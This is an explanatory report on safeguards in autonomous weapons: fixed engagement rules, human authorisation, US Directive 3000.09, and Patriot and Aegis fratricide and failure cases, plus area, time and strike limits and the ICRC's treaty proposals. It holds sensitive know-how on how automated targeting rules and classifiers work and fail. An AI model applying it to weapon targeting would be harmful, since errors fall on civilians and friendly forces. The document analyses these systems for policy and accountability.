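# Hard-coded rules and human authorisation as safeguards in autonomous military systems

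## How fixed rules and human approval fit into a weapon system

Hard-coded rules and human authorisation are two safeguards that armed forces build into weapons that can find, choose or attack targets with little human help. A hard-coded rule limits where the machine may search, what it may fire at, or for how long. Human authorisation holds the machine at some step until a person lets it continue. Both safeguards are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. In May 1943, American forces first used a torpedo that homed in on the sound of a submarine, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Air-defence systems that can fire without a new order for each target date from the 1980s.

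A decision point is a fixed place in a sequence of actions where the system must meet a set condition or get a person's approval before it continues. A hard-coded constraint is a limit built into the software or hardware before use that the system cannot change while it operates. An authorisation step is a decision point that the system can pass only with approval from one or more people.

### One engagement, from detection to damage check

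An engagement is the sequence from detecting a target to striking it, which the military also calls the "detect-to-engage" sequence or the kill chain. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for the manuals of shipboard combat systems, divides the sequence into detection and entry; tracking and identification; evaluating threats and pairing each with a weapon; and engagement, followed by an assessment. NAVSEA, the US Navy command that buys and maintains ships, writes that Aegis, the Navy's main air-defence system, compresses all this into seconds.

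When a ship's radar picks up an echo, the software decides whether it is an object or clutter from the waves. If the software classifies the echo as clutter, it never becomes a target and the crew never learns of it.

If it passes, the computers start a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and heading. The Aegis radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A part of the system called Command and Decision merges reports from several sensors into a single track file. Every later step uses that file, and nobody in the ship's windowless operations room sees the missile itself.

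Next, a person or a machine has to label the track as friendly, hostile or unknown, and many fixed rules apply at this step. On the Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy fits to aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, "identification and engagement doctrine statements" make it possible to automate the whole sequence, according to the FAS guide to naval systems. A doctrine statement works as an if-then rule. An invented one might read: if a track closes on the ship above a set speed and below a set height, and sends no friendly reply, label it hostile. The crew can enter some doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions (*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* has a place for this in the manual). That makes "hard-coded" a slightly loose term, but it still fits the definition above because the combat system cannot change the rule itself, though the crew can.

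The computer then ranks the threats and pairs each with a weapon that can reach it in time. A fixed rule can end the engagement at this stage too. For example, if a rule bars fire along the bearing of a friendly ship, the computer assigns no weapon to a threat on that bearing.

In one mode, the Ship Self-Defense System displays a recommendation to engage and waits for an operator's authorisation. In automatic mode, it starts firing, jamming or releasing decoys without it. A diagram in *Integrated Ship Defense* (2001) shows separate workstations for a sensor supervisor and a weapons supervisor, so one person can object to the sensor picture and another to the decision to fire.

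The launcher then releases the interceptor, and the sensors check whether the incoming missile is still flying. If it is, the system returns to ranking threats and again needs permission to fire, with less time to get it. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) divides this work into three functions: detect, control and engage. Most of the points where a rule or a person can stop the shot are in the control function.

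### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons describe the human operator as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot strike until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system strikes by itself unless a person stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, the person's role ends once the weapon is activated. One way to tell the first two apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing because she is overwhelmed, distracted or cut off by jamming. The system holds fire if she is in the loop and strikes if she is on it.

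The same weapon can move between these positions. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Phalanx, a Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. Normally a sailor controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can track, the operator turns on an automatic mode and the gun engages them faster than a human could. The loop terms therefore describe a mode of use, and a promise that a weapon "has a human in the loop" gives little assurance without a list of the weapon's other modes.

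A system with a "human in the loop" can involve less human control than the term suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes "fire and forget" missiles in this category because a person chose the target, even though the missile homes in after launch without further human help or approval.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its official definitions in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and its 2023 replacement of the same title. The definitions depend on who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" single targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let an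 operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The 2023 text replaced the 2012 terms "human operator" and "human-supervised" with "operator" and "operator-supervised". The change is probably not a cause for concern, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out both the missing word and the definition.

The Congressional Research Service matches the three categories to the loop terms roughly as follows.

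| Category in the directive | Loop term | Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | The operator | No attack begins | Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | Aegis or Patriot air defence in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | Out of the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | Israel's Harpy drone, which hunts radars |

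The boundary between the first row and the others is less sharp than it looks in the table, partly because it depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the operator's choice still covers each tank, wherever it has gone.

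Because of the word "intended", a weapon that can do everything alone can still count as semi-autonomous. Just Security cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can run an entire mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each target. An outside observer cannot tell whether the software enforces this kind of approval, so that the drone cannot bypass it, or only the operating procedure requires it, so that a new order could remove it.

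American policy does not require a human in the loop, although politicians, journalists and some generals often say it does. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, writes that the drafters deliberately left the phrase out. He has an interest in defending his own office's work, but the text supports his reading, and CNAS had read the 2012 version the same way. The Department of Defense requires a design that lets commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets requirements for design and testing, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The phrase "human in the loop" does appear in American nuclear policy, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which may be one source of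 the confusion.

The term "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government described it that way in a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and said its meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Horowitz gives an example of how broadly the term can apply. A commander authorises force, and a pilot launches a missile into an area without communications, where nobody can recall it. The missile then turns on its seeker, finds a target and destroys it. Horowitz argues that this satisfies the directive because accountable people decided to use force and to launch the missile.

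He would drop the loop vocabulary because it suggests a continuous supervision that ordinary guided missiles never had. That seems fair as a point about words, but he passes quickly over a consequence. If human judgment may end at launch, what happens between launch and impact depends on the limits inside the weapon.

### Rules and learned components

Those limits can be of two technical kinds. One is a rule-based component, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote. CNAS describes the classic version in autonomous weapons, a library of approved targets. The software compares sensor data with the library's entries, and the weapon does not attack if nothing matches. An engineer can read the library and, after a shot, determine which entry triggered it.

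A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers show a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, many thousands of labelled images, and the training process adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers mostly agree with the labels. It can then recognise a launcher under a camouflage net, even when the launcher matches no library entry. But the classifier contains no readable statement of why something counts as a launcher, and its makers know how reliable it is only from tests on images that may not resemble the battlefield.

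Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties of a weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the American definition covers purely mechanical devices, even landmines (which the directive excludes from its scope), as well as weapons with the most sophisticated AI. A weapon with a learned classifier can still require a person's approval before every shot. Developers can train a classifier, freeze it and test it like any other part, so it need not keep learning in use. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes how the system operates. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that kept learning in the field could almost certainly never pass the tests that armed forces need.

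Designers can constrain a learned classifier with fixed rules. For example, a drone might be permitted to attack only if the classifier labels the object a missile launcher with a score of at least 0.95, the object lies inside a marked area, and the time is before 18:00. The programmer wrote the whole condition, and the drone cannot alter it. The limits on place and time are about as reliable as the drone's navigation and clock, but the limit on the kind of target depends on the classifier. If the classifier labels a fuel lorry a missile launcher with a score of 0.97, and the lorry is in the marked area before 18:00, the rule permits the attack even though it has worked exactly as written. A rule against striking ambulances fails in the same way whenever the classifier does not recognise one. The fixed rules confine attacks caused by the classifier's mistakes to the marked area and the time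 before 18:00, but they cannot detect those mistakes.

### The British statement of 2018

Britain made an early official version of the claim that such arrangements amount to human control. Before that, in a 2017 doctrine paper, the Ministry of Defence had defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This position was easy to hold because hardly any machine could have met the definition, and Lundgren and Wood suspect that this was the definition's purpose. *Shifting definitions* (July 2018), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, welcomed signs that the ministry was loosening the definition.

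The following month, governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Britain presented a working paper called "Human Machine Touchpoints", which Kelsey Atherton reported on for C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication. The British government described human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from political decisions through research, requirements and detailed design to legal review and user training. It wrote that people set the parameters beforehand for systems that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, because the firing is too fast for direct control. For guided missiles, it promised that the parameters of an attack "cannot be arbitrarily changed by the weapon after launch". The United States took a similar position at the same meeting, arguing in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use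 of Emerging Technologies* (2018) that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

Atherton judged that this was neither in the loop nor on it, and called it almost a "human-in-the-code" model. The British claim has some merit, because a missile that cannot rewrite its own limits is easier to test and trust than one that can. But people who set parameters in advance are predicting a situation they will not see. The British paper also ties the attack to "information received from trusted sources", which leaves open what happens when a trusted source is wrong.

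### Three questions about the claim

The claim that fixed rules and human approval keep a weapon under control therefore contains three claims, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true. The glossary of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive lists causes of failure that suggest how this can happen.

A fixed rule can produce the wrong result because of a software coding error. Even a rule written exactly as its author intended can fail in a battlefield situation the author did not anticipate.

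These safeguards depend on accurate inputs, which malfunctions, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) can corrupt. The ship's doctrine statement acts on the track file, and the drone's rule acts on the classifier's score. If either input is false, even a perfect rule can produce a wrong attack or fail to stop one.

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person giving it can refuse in practice. The department lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. An operator needs a way to reject the machine's proposal, time to do so, some information that did not come from that machine, and superiors who will accept it when she holds fire and turns out to be wrong.

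## Fixed engagement rules in air defence and homing weapons

For more than forty years, armed forces have used weapons that pick targets by written rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, gives as examples the Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system, the Patriot missile battery and loitering munitions of the Harpy type, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Their rules for attacking rely mostly on simple measurements, such as speed, height, direction and radio signals, so investigators can often trace a wrong shot, or a failure to fire, to the rule that caused it.

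### Aegis doctrine statements

The US Navy automated its air defence because people could not do the calculations fast enough. Young explains in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (1992) that once radar directed the weapons, crews could no longer run the steps from detection to engagement by hand. The Navy worked on ideas for a faster system from the late 1960s and first deployed Aegis in 1983, on a new class of cruisers. According to a paper from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, crews had previously made separate systems work together through skill and training, but on Aegis ships automated responses "governed by 'doctrine'" took over much of that work.

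The thresholds in real doctrine statements are not public, but with invented numbers filled in, one could look like this:

> If a track is within 20 nautical miles, on a bearing between 030 and 110 degrees, faster than 500 knots, lower than 1,000 feet, closing on the ship, and has sent no valid friend-or-foe reply, then label it hostile and assign a missile.

The last condition refers to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Every condition must hold, so each extra one narrows the rule. If the crew raises the minimum speed to 700 knots, the rule excludes more friendly jets, but it also excludes a cruise missile flying at 550 knots. The bearing limits exclude directions from which the crew expects friendly traffic, so the rule also does not apply to an enemy attacking from one of those directions.

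The quantities in the example are realistic. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) describes a simulation of an Aegis cruiser's operations room, developed with the help of Navy air-defence experts. Each simulated aircraft has a course, a speed of up to 1,800 knots, a height of up to 60,000 feet, a size on radar, a point of origin, radar emissions of its own and replies in five IFF modes. The program stores both the true values and the values the crew believes, which depend on how skilled, experienced and tired the sailors are. A doctrine statement on a real ship never has access to the true values.

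Airliners in the simulation can lose their transponders in flight, and Calfee notes that one descending towards an airport near the cruiser could become a significant concern for the crew. That airliner would already meet the conditions on closing and identification in the invented rule above, so only the limits on position, speed and height would still protect it.

The crew enters the statements and can switch each one on and off. Calfee assigns the use of doctrine to the combat systems coordinator, while the tactical action officers order warnings and missile shots. Both Aegis and Patriot can revert quickly from automatic mode to human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

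Ships still misidentify friendly aircraft. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea for a threat and shot it down with an SM-2 missile, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Navy officials said the incident was preventable, even under the pressure of Houthi missile and drone attacks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown, and a near miss on another jet, to many problems, some systemic.

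### Phalanx and Harpy

Phalanx applies a much shorter rule. *Aegis Modernization Program*, from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists the gun among the components of the Aegis combat system, but Phalanx has its own radar and can work alone. The radar measures a contact's range, speed and heading. The software discards anything moving away, anything on a course that could not hit the ship, and anything slower than a minimum speed or faster than a maximum, and treats the rest as targets. The crew can adjust the two speeds within the system's limits and switch automatic mode on and off.

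The gun does not check for an IFF reply, so a friendly aircraft that flies at the ship fast enough meets its criteria for a target. This risk is tolerable because the gun has a short range and very little except a missile flies straight at a warship at several hundred knots. The crew has to handle the exceptions by keeping the gun out of automatic mode when friendly aircraft are expected.

Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, senses only the radio signals that reach its receiver. Before launch, its crew loads a list of enemy radar signals and sets a search area. The drone flies there, circles, and compares the signals it receives with the list. It dives on the source of a signal only if the signal matches one on the list closely enough. The crew of the original model cannot intervene after launch.

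A radar signal identifies the type of transmitter fairly well, but not who owns it or who is standing next to it. The enemy can also defeat a rule that targets radar signals by switching the radar off, though this may be good enough for the attacker, since a radar that is off cannot guide missiles.

### How Patriot sorts its targets

Patriot, the US Army's mobile air-defence system, has to distinguish more kinds of target. A battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station that can run the missiles manually or automatically, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The news agency UPI (2003) reported that the system could handle between 90 and 125 tracks at a time. Operators tell it which types of object to intercept, such as aircraft, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air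 Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

For ballistic missiles such as the Iraqi Scud, the 1991 software also predicted the target's next position. When the radar found an object that looked like a Scud, the computer calculated where a Scud would be at the radar's next look and ignored everything outside a "range gate" around that position. If the object appeared inside the gate, the software confirmed it as a Scud, and if it was also within firing range, the system fired.

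There is also a rule for holding fire, based on where the incoming missile is predicted to land. A military spokeswoman told Arms Control Today that Patriots did not fire at six Iraqi missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because of their predicted impact area (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). UPI's figures imply five such missiles, which it reported were on course to land harmlessly in unpopulated areas.

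### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

During the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Scud because it was searching the wrong part of the sky. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO traced the failure to the way the weapons control computer handled time.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict the Scud's next position, the software had to convert that count into seconds, which means multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. Each tick therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds too small. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

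100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

In a third of a second a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. GAO calculated how the error grew with running time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
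| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the final shift would be nearer 575 metres, still too large for the system to track the missile.

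Patriot's designers built it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection, so the clock would not run long enough for the lost fraction of a tick to matter. The error grows with both target speed and running time, and in Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in place for days and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound.

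On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Army officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack.

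An authorisation step could not have helped here because the system had lost track of the Scud and gave operators no target to approve or refuse. Rebooting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told the crew how often to do it.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003

Twelve years later, Patriot batteries in Iraq and Kuwait made the opposite mistake. Up to 40 American batteries and 22 from allied countries took part in the 2003 invasion, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as Harpy does. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight of these engagements as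 certain successes and one as probable. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a symbol on a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired.

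The rule that the Tornado matched was broad. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its airfield also fitted them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

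The identification check failed because of problems on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder, Mode 4, had a fault. The board thought the most likely cause was a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit, and it found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

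A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Enemy missiles never reply, but neither does a friendly jet with a dead transponder, and a battery without the right codes cannot identify a friendly aircraft whose transponder is working. The rule gives the same result in all three cases.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, and it listed those rules among the causes of the accident.

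On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was on a bombing run, according to CBS News. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If all three sites were reading tracks with the same false label, three human checks offered little more protection than one.

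Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, an investigation for a Dallas television station, asked whether chronic problems in the newly upgraded system had contributed to the shootdown. His account, quoted in the AI Incident Database, describes crews seeing false ballistic missiles on their screens. Some were friendly aircraft, and others corresponded to nothing. In one command post, he watched a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, run in shouting at the operators not to shoot.

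The Defense Science Board gave a statistical reason why such errors were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, against nine engagements of enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report. But even a rate that low can produce a large share of wrong shots when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. If the batteries fired only at the nine missiles and two aircraft, 18 per cent of their targets were friendly.

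The board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other sensors, and that the system operated largely automatically, with operators trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but when many friendly aircraft were flying it made automation bias more likely, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

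Most of the proposed changes did not alter the classification rule. The British reviewers recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence wrote in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for repairing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. In 2005 DOT&E wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulated targets in realistic types and numbers, "including friendly aircraft".

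The British board wanted the rule itself tightened. A list restricted to the missiles that Iraq was known to own would probably have spared the Tornado, but it might also have missed a missile that Iraq had bought in secret and left the battery's crew undefended against it.

### What decades of service can prove

Defenders of autonomous weapons often point to this history. CNAS reviewed eight decades of weapons with autonomous functions and calls them effective, reliable and safe in combat. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) describes rapid defence against missiles as a generally accepted battlefield necessity. He argues that people always control such weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them.

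Fixed rules let a ship respond to an attack by several missiles when its crew has no time to deliberate, and the Patriots of 2003 did stop the ballistic missiles they fired at. Written rules also make failures easier to diagnose and correct. Investigators could name the engagement conditions that the Tornado had met, and the Army corrected the Patriot clock five days after it received the Israeli data.

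Dhahran complicates Deveraux's version of the argument. The designers' choices governed the battery, as he describes, but the designers had expected a different war, and the soldiers there could not tell that this mattered.

Years in service are also a poor measure of how much a rule has been tested in combat. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, could search for its target by radar, but CNAS notes that the Navy never used it in combat and no longer has it. Even when a weapon has been used in combat, the results are sometimes disputed. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public argument over how well Patriot worked in 1991, in which two official Army studies conflicted with an analysis by two MIT scientists. UPI quotes William Cohen, then Secretary of Defense, saying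 in January 2001 that "the Patriot didn't work".

Patriot's 2003 results were better, but the test was easier in some respects. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, thought the Iraqi missiles were slower than Scuds and easier to hit, and that Patriot could not handle low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly disagreed. It considered the task somewhat demanding because the missiles had a short range and had to be intercepted at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

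The largest limit on this evidence is that some of the weapons operated where they were unlikely to hit civilians. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American mine fielded by the Navy in 1979, which was anchored in deep water, used sound to detect submarines and released a torpedo at any that matched its target signature. The risk of a wrong attack was extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine did not target surface ships, and friendly submarines knew to stay away. Phalanx has similar advantages when it fires over open sea. By contrast, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was near a commercial airway in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, though CNAS blames the ship's overloaded commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented the attack.

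The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small munition designed to hunt missile launchers on land, but declined to field it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high. Such caution is sensible, but it means that the weapons with long service are mostly ones whose setting already suited a fixed rule. Radar can distinguish an incoming missile from almost everything else near a ship by its speed and direction. No similar measurement distinguishes a launcher from the lorries parked around it in a town, or a soldier from civilians.

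## Limits on where, when and against what a weapon may act

When a weapon's sensors cannot reliably distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry, its users can still reduce the number of lorries it encounters. Before launch, they can hard-code a permitted area, a time window, a list of target types, a list of places it must not strike, a maximum number of strikes, and a fixed response to losing contact. These constraints do not make the weapon better at recognising its target.

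### Areas, clocks and lists

Suppose a crew sends a drone to hunt a mobile launcher. The boundary of the permitted area is stored as coordinates. The drone has to check both its own position and the position it calculates for the object it has found, because it may see something outside the area while flying inside it. Checking the time window takes only a clock, but the designers have to decide whether the attack must start or finish before the window closes. If the drone begins a 40-second dive ten seconds before then, the strike is permitted only if the rule applies to the start of the attack.

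Armed forces already use lists to control what their soldiers attack. *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022), an article by Camilla Cooper of the Norwegian Defence University College on the Lieber Institute's law blog at West Point, describes the main ones. A target list gives the categories that forces may attack in a particular conflict. A restricted target list covers people and objects that are legally or politically difficult to attack, and a no-strike list covers those that forces may not attack at all, such as hospitals.

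A no-strike list is a weak safeguard by itself because it does not protect a hospital that someone forgot to enter. By contrast, a weapon limited to a target list does not attack a type of vehicle that someone forgot to enter. A no-strike list therefore works better as an extra check on a narrow target list. It also suits buildings, which have fixed coordinates, better than vehicles.

A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If a classifier mislabels a common model of lorry as a launcher, it will probably do the same for other lorries of that model. Without a cap, a vehicle with 20 rockets could strike 20 of them, whereas a drone with one warhead could strike only one.

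The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". These requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, three senior officials must verify before formal development begins that the design meets these requirements, and that the weapon's targeting logic and planned use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets.

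The directive sets no maximum area or time. A search of 500 square kilometres over two days would meet its design rule if the commander intended it and the weapon kept to it. The commander would still have to obey the law of war, but the rule only guards against a weapon that exceeds its orders, not against orders that are too broad.

These requirements may not last. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, the White House order set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which passed in early September 2026, and calls for a review every year.

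### How area and time change the risk

The effect of these limits is easy to estimate. Suppose that civilian vehicles resembling the target turn up at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour (an invented figure). The average number that the weapon meets is that rate multiplied by the area and the time:

0.02 × 25 square kilometres × 2 hours = 1

0.02 × 5 square kilometres × 0.5 hours = 0.05

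The large search meets an average of one such vehicle, and the small search meets an average of 0.05, or one in every 20 searches. If the vehicles turn up independently of each other, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−average), which is about 63 per cent for the large search and 5 per cent for the small one.

| Search | Area (km²) | Hours | Similar vehicles per km² per hour | Average number met | Chance of meeting at least one |
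|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and long | 25 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 63% |
| Smaller area | 5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Shorter time | 25 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Small and short | 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Small and short, heavy traffic | 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 63% |
| Twenty small, short searches | 100 in total | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 | 63% |

The last two rows show how the benefit can disappear. If traffic is 20 times heavier than the planners assumed, the small search is as risky as the large one. The same happens if a force launches 20 drones, each with its own small area. A limit on each weapon therefore achieves little without some limit on how many weapons a force uses.

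A cap on strikes gives only limited protection here. Suppose the weapon attacks every vehicle it meets that resembles the launcher, but never finds the launcher itself. Without a cap, the large search produces one wrong strike on average. A cap of one strike lowers that average only to 0.63, because it cannot prevent the first mistake.

Tight limits also make a weapon less effective, because the target may have left the area. A launcher that drives at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, in any direction. To be sure of covering it, the weapon would have to search a circle of 314 square kilometres, where it would encounter about three similar civilian vehicles in half an hour. A circle of 5 square kilometres covers only the first two and a half minutes of the launcher's drive. So a small search area is practical only if the force has recent information about the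 target.

The Department of Defense relies on the same effect when it classifies "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous. The crew has to use tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that only the operator's chosen targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area where it can find a target, when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on good aim and timing, and the seeker may be unable to distinguish a chosen tank from another one nearby.

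### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a new treaty to make such limits binding. It explained the limits in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025).

The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit how long each weapon operates, over what area, and how many engagements it can undertake. To the maximum extent feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene or switch it off in time. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need an effective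 mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon can assess its strikes in advance only if the number of possible outcomes is small. When activating the weapon, the user cannot tell which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. Every strike must still be lawful, so the user has to assess all the possible strikes beforehand, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active.

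The restriction on target types has a similar basis. A tank remains a military object as long as it works. A civilian lorry carrying soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while they use it that way, and a lorry full of fleeing civilians may have the same shape. The ICRC contrasts the lorry case with a weapon triggered by an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel, which a merchant ship is less likely to match.

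The restriction on civilian presence is the most demanding. In the arithmetic above, it means that the rate of similar civilian vehicles must be close to zero. According to the ICRC, most current autonomous weapons meet this condition because forces use them where civilians are absent or keep civilians out with barriers. The restriction would rule out attacks in most towns and on many roads behind a front line, where an army hunting mobile launchers would often want to send its drones. Armies buying loitering munitions for such attacks therefore have a reason to resist it.

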